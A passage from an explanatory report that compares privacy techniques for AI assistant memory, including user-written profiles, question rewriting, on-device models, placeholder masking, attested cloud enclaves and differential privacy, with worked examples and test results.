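| Sealed servers | Nothing, if the protections work | Special hardware, and trust in the provider | Nearly all |
| Pooled learning with formal privacy protection | Statistics about many users | Less accurate statistics | Improvements for everyone, but little fitting to one person |

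Few studies compare these options directly, so the last column is partly a judgement.

### Questions and written profiles

In the spreadsheet example, asking "Excel or Google Sheets?" led to an answer worth 0.95 out of 1. A written profile saves the user from answering the same question again. The vegetarian's profile might read, "Vegetarian. About $40 a week for food. I use Google Sheets. Keep answers short."

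The user can read the whole profile in a few seconds, correct it and paste it into another company's assistant. The company running the assistant still receives the profile with each request, but it doesn't have to search old chats to produce it. However, the profile goes out of date unless the user edits it, and it leaves out anything the user didn't think to mention.

Experiments with profiles have been disappointing. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people preferred a generic model to one with a text profile. In another, an intake survey did not make Google DeepMind's chatbot seem more useful. But neither experiment tested profiles that users write themselves. Those might do better, because a user can list just the facts they are tired of repeating, while a general survey collects their hobbies whether or not they matter.

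Separate profiles stop facts from crossing from one part of life to another, and they reduce the damage if one profile leaks. For the Berlin data engineer in Garimella's example, one profile would mention his employer and another his pregnant wife, Maria, so neither would identify him as easily as both together. But separate profiles don't hide anything from the company, which holds them all under the same account.

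### Rewriting a question before sending it

People often reveal more than a question requires. Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that checks a user's message before it reaches ChatGPT. It uses a model that imitates ChatGPT's memory system to predict what ChatGPT might save. If the prediction contains something sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

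The researchers tested rewrites of about 36 questions that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. They made the rewrites either by fine-tuning a model on users' data or by putting ten examples in a model's prompt.

| Result | Fine-tuned model | Model with examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judged the rewrite less personal | 94.4% | 100% |
| Two of the researchers judged the rewrite more private | 100% | 95.8% |
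| The two researchers judged that ChatGPT's answer was still as useful | 87% | 91% |

These are good results from a small test. Even if all 36 rewrites succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. The test also measured which wording was less personal, but didn't check what ChatGPT would save from the rewritten question. That question still comes from the user's account, so someone who sends ten impersonal questions about quitting cannabis reveals a good deal.

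Rewriting works best when the personal details can become part of the request. "I'm vegetarian and broke, what should I cook?" can become "What are some cheap vegetarian dinners?" with no loss. Rewriting works badly when the answer depends on many details. One user asked about diabetes and listed their weight, symptoms and a high blood sugar result. The fine-tuned model's rewrite referred only to "their personal data and symptoms", which is too vague for a useful answer.

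### Keeping data on the device

If an assistant's memory and model both run on the user's phone, the company doesn't need a copy of the data. The kind of memory ChatGPT keeps would easily fit on a phone. Users in the study by Dash and colleagues had about 32 short notes each, which is a few kilobytes of text. A full record of someone's behaviour is much larger. *From Volume to Value* (2026) argues that phones can't store all of it for an assistant to search, so the main problem is deciding what to keep.

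In October 2026, Google introduced a system for protecting this data on Android phones. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a vault that the phone's hardware isolates from the operating system. An assistant in the vault could search the user's calendar, summarise the day and let only the summary out. Someone who hacked the operating system should still be unable to read the database. Google has not yet connected the vault to the Android software that would run AI models inside it.

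The main drawback of running an assistant on the phone is that the model is weaker. In the diary study, GPT-4.1-mini picked up on fewer than half as many of users' references to the past as GPT-5.5 did. Neither model runs on a phone, but the gap shows how much less useful a memory can be with a weaker model.

Phone models also have less room for memories in their prompts. *Clustering-driven Memory Compression for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) proposes compressing the memories, though they still take up some of the prompt. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) describes a method that takes up none of the prompt. A program on the phone reads examples of the user's behaviour and produces a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which attaches to the main model. The user can't read or edit an adapter as they could a written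 profile. But if they delete an example, the phone can build a new adapter without it, and the main model never contained the data.

### Hiding only the private details

A phone can also keep the private details and send the rest of a request to a larger model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, built a system that does this. Suppose a user asks an assistant to remember their doctor's email address. The process has three steps:

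1. A small model on the phone finds the address and replaces it with the placeholder EMAIL_1. The phone stores the real address.
2. The assistant in the cloud remembers that the doctor's address is EMAIL_1, and uses the placeholder in its answers.
3. The phone puts the real address back before the user sees the answer.

A placeholder preserves more meaning than a blank because it shows what kind of text is missing, such as an email address. With three existing memory systems, this method reduced performance by at most 1.6% compared with sending everything. This is one of the few measurements of how much a more private memory reduces quality.

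The small models were also good at finding private details. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 84.7 out of 100 on the harder of two tests, compared with 78.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 0.6-billion model took 1.6 seconds per message on a data-centre chip, so it would probably take longer on a phone.

The users in the harder test were invented, and each revealed about 750 private details. If the phone missed 5% of them, about 37 would reach the cloud. Placeholders also fail when the model has to reason about the hidden detail. A model given "I'm allergic to ALLERGY_1" can't determine whether pad thai is safe. The system lets users choose how sensitive a detail must be before the phone hides it, so they could reveal the allergy. Alternatively, the phone could check the recipe itself.

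Perplexity sells a product that divides the work in a similar way. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that since September the company's agent has been able to start a task in the cloud and hand the confidential parts to a smaller model on the user's Mac. For a tax return, the Mac could read the payslips while the cloud model looked up the rules.

### Servers that the provider says it cannot read

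Some tasks need a larger model and all the private details. Apple introduced special servers for these tasks, called Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google".

Both systems rely on remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement of which software it is running. The user's phone sends an encrypted request that only approved software can open. The server decrypts it inside an enclave, an area of the machine that its administrators can't inspect. It then generates the answer and erases the request.

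Google paid the security company NCC Group to review its system, and the review took 100 person-days (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2025). The reviewers concluded that the system gives users strong protection from a rogue employee (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025). It can't protect them from Google as a whole. At the time of the review, phones relied on a central Google system to check the servers' signed statements, so Google could have made that system approve altered software that copied users' data.

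Anderson and colleagues consider some version of this power unavoidable, because a chip has to read the data it processes and Google designs the chips. In theory, fully homomorphic encryption could process data without decrypting it, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such techniques can handle. So the claim that "not even Google" can access the data is fair if it means Google's staff, but for Google as an organisation, it depends on the company keeping its word.

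Companies can make a broken promise easier to detect. At launch, Google published digital fingerprints of the software on its servers. A fingerprint shows whether the software has changed, but not what it does. Apple publishes the software itself so that outsiders can inspect it. In 2026 Apple began running some AI features on Google's servers, as described in its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For parts that could leak data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so that one dishonest supplier could not defeat the check alone. *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple also shows users a notice when a feature sends data to Google Cloud.

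A server that erases everything after each request keeps no memory of the user. The phone can instead store the memory and send the relevant parts with each request. Google announced a different plan in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that Google would store each user's memory in encrypted form and keep the keys only on the user's devices. An enclave on the server would decrypt the memory for a request, add anything new and encrypt it again. Phones could also check the server's software before sending data.

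If this works, a court that ordered Google to hand over the assistant's memory of a user would get only encrypted text. But sealing a server only controls who can read the data. The software could still use a conversation about debt to choose an advertisement for a loan.

### Differential privacy

Companies also want data from many users to improve their assistants for everyone. Differential privacy limits what this can reveal about any one of them. A method *M* that turns a dataset into a published result is differentially private if

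$$
P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\times P(M(D')\in S)
$$

Here *D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and *S* is any set of possible results. The condition means that changing one person's data can't make any result more than *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely. If ε is 0, that person's data has no effect on the result. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, changing their data can at most triple the probability of a result.

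Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, achieves this with coin tosses. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 users are vegetarian. Each user's phone tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the phone reports the truth; if tails, the phone tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Each report is therefore true with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. A vegetarian's phone is three times as likely to report "yes" as a meat-eater's (¾ compared with ¼), so ε is ln 3.

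If a share *p* of users are vegetarian, the expected share of "yes" reports is

$$
\lambda=\tfrac{3}{4}p+\tfrac{1}{4}(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{p}{2}
$$

The company can therefore estimate *p* as 2λ − ½. If 1,000 of the 10,000 users are vegetarian, about 3,000 phones report "yes", which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 10%. The random errors mostly cancel out, so the estimate will usually be between 8% and 12%. With only 100 users, the typical error would be about 9 percentage points, almost as large as the true figure.

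The reports are much less useful for suggesting dinner. Of the 3,000 users whose phones report "yes", only about 750 are vegetarian, so the company would be right more often if it assumed that everyone eats meat. A signal that is right 75% of the time is more useful when users are evenly divided, but even in the spreadsheet example, it raises the answer's value only from 0.76 to 0.80.

The company could learn more by asking the same question repeatedly. If a phone tossed new coins each time, the majority of 15 reports would be right 98% of the time, and most of the privacy would be gone. The phone should therefore save its first report and repeat it.

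This weakness arises because personalisation requires one person's data to change the answer a lot, which the definition of differential privacy forbids. Suppose an assistant's dinner suggestions had to meet that definition with ε = ln 3. If it suggested steak to a meat-eater 60% of the time, it would have to suggest steak to an otherwise identical vegetarian at least 20% of the time.

A suggestion that only the user sees doesn't need differential privacy, so a company can apply it when improving the shared model and let the phone use the exact profile to fit answers to the user. This could preserve much of the benefit, since pooled training produced about three-quarters of the gain in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, though without added noise. The phone would still have to determine when the user's preferences are an exception to the shared pattern. *From Personal to Collective* (2025),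 which combines individual and shared memories, gives the example of someone who likes niche films when most people prefer mainstream ones.

Companies can also get more accurate statistics by collecting the true answers and adding noise to the total. With ε at ln 3, the typical error in the number of vegetarians would be about one person, compared with 87 for randomised response. But whoever adds the noise has to see the true answers. A sealed server could add the noise. Slides USENIX published in 2026 describe a Google system in which a language model analyses data inside such servers and only anonymised totals can leave.

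### What still needs wider data

Some requests depend on more than the user can remember or would want to type. Someone trying to arrange dinner with three friends could list their free evenings, but they wanted the assistant to check the calendar for them. Other facts only show up in measurements. In the study of the stress chatbot, one user learned from a ring's data that poor sleep was causing their stress.

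AI assistants increasingly have broad access to personal data. For example, Siri in Apple's iOS 27 can use messages and emails to answer questions, according to *How Much Of Your Personal Data* (Ahmed, 2026). But a task often needs only a small part of the data. To find an evening for dinner in the next two weeks, the assistant needs to know only which of the 14 evenings are free, not the names of appointments, the other guests or last year's calendar. The phone could work out the free evenings and send only those, and the permission could end once the dinner is booked.

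If the user wants to eat near their last appointment, the assistant also needs a location. It can ask for that separately.

A pattern in sleep takes longer to find. Suppose someone sleeps 40 minutes less after drinking coffee in the evening, and their sleep typically varies by 60 minutes from night to night for other reasons. With *n* nights of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

$$
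60\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}
$$

After two weeks, with seven nights of evening coffee and seven without, the standard error of the difference in average sleep is 32 minutes, so a 40-minute difference could easily be chance. After eight weeks the standard error is 16 minutes, and a 40-minute difference is fairly clear. The assistant therefore needs about two months of data on hours of sleep and evening coffees, and the phone can do the calculation. Afterwards the assistant could delete the nightly records and keep one sentence about coffee.

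Collecting more kinds of data could make the result less reliable. If the assistant tested 20 habits that had no effect on sleep, and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, it would find one false pattern on average. It should start with habits that the user suspects and check any surprising result against data from new nights.

Wider access also needs limits on what the data can be used for, because a company may use the same data for advertising, as Sattelberg reported of Personal Intelligence. For example, someone who lets an assistant read two months of sleep data to find out why they are tired has not asked for that data to be used to advertise sleeping pills to them.
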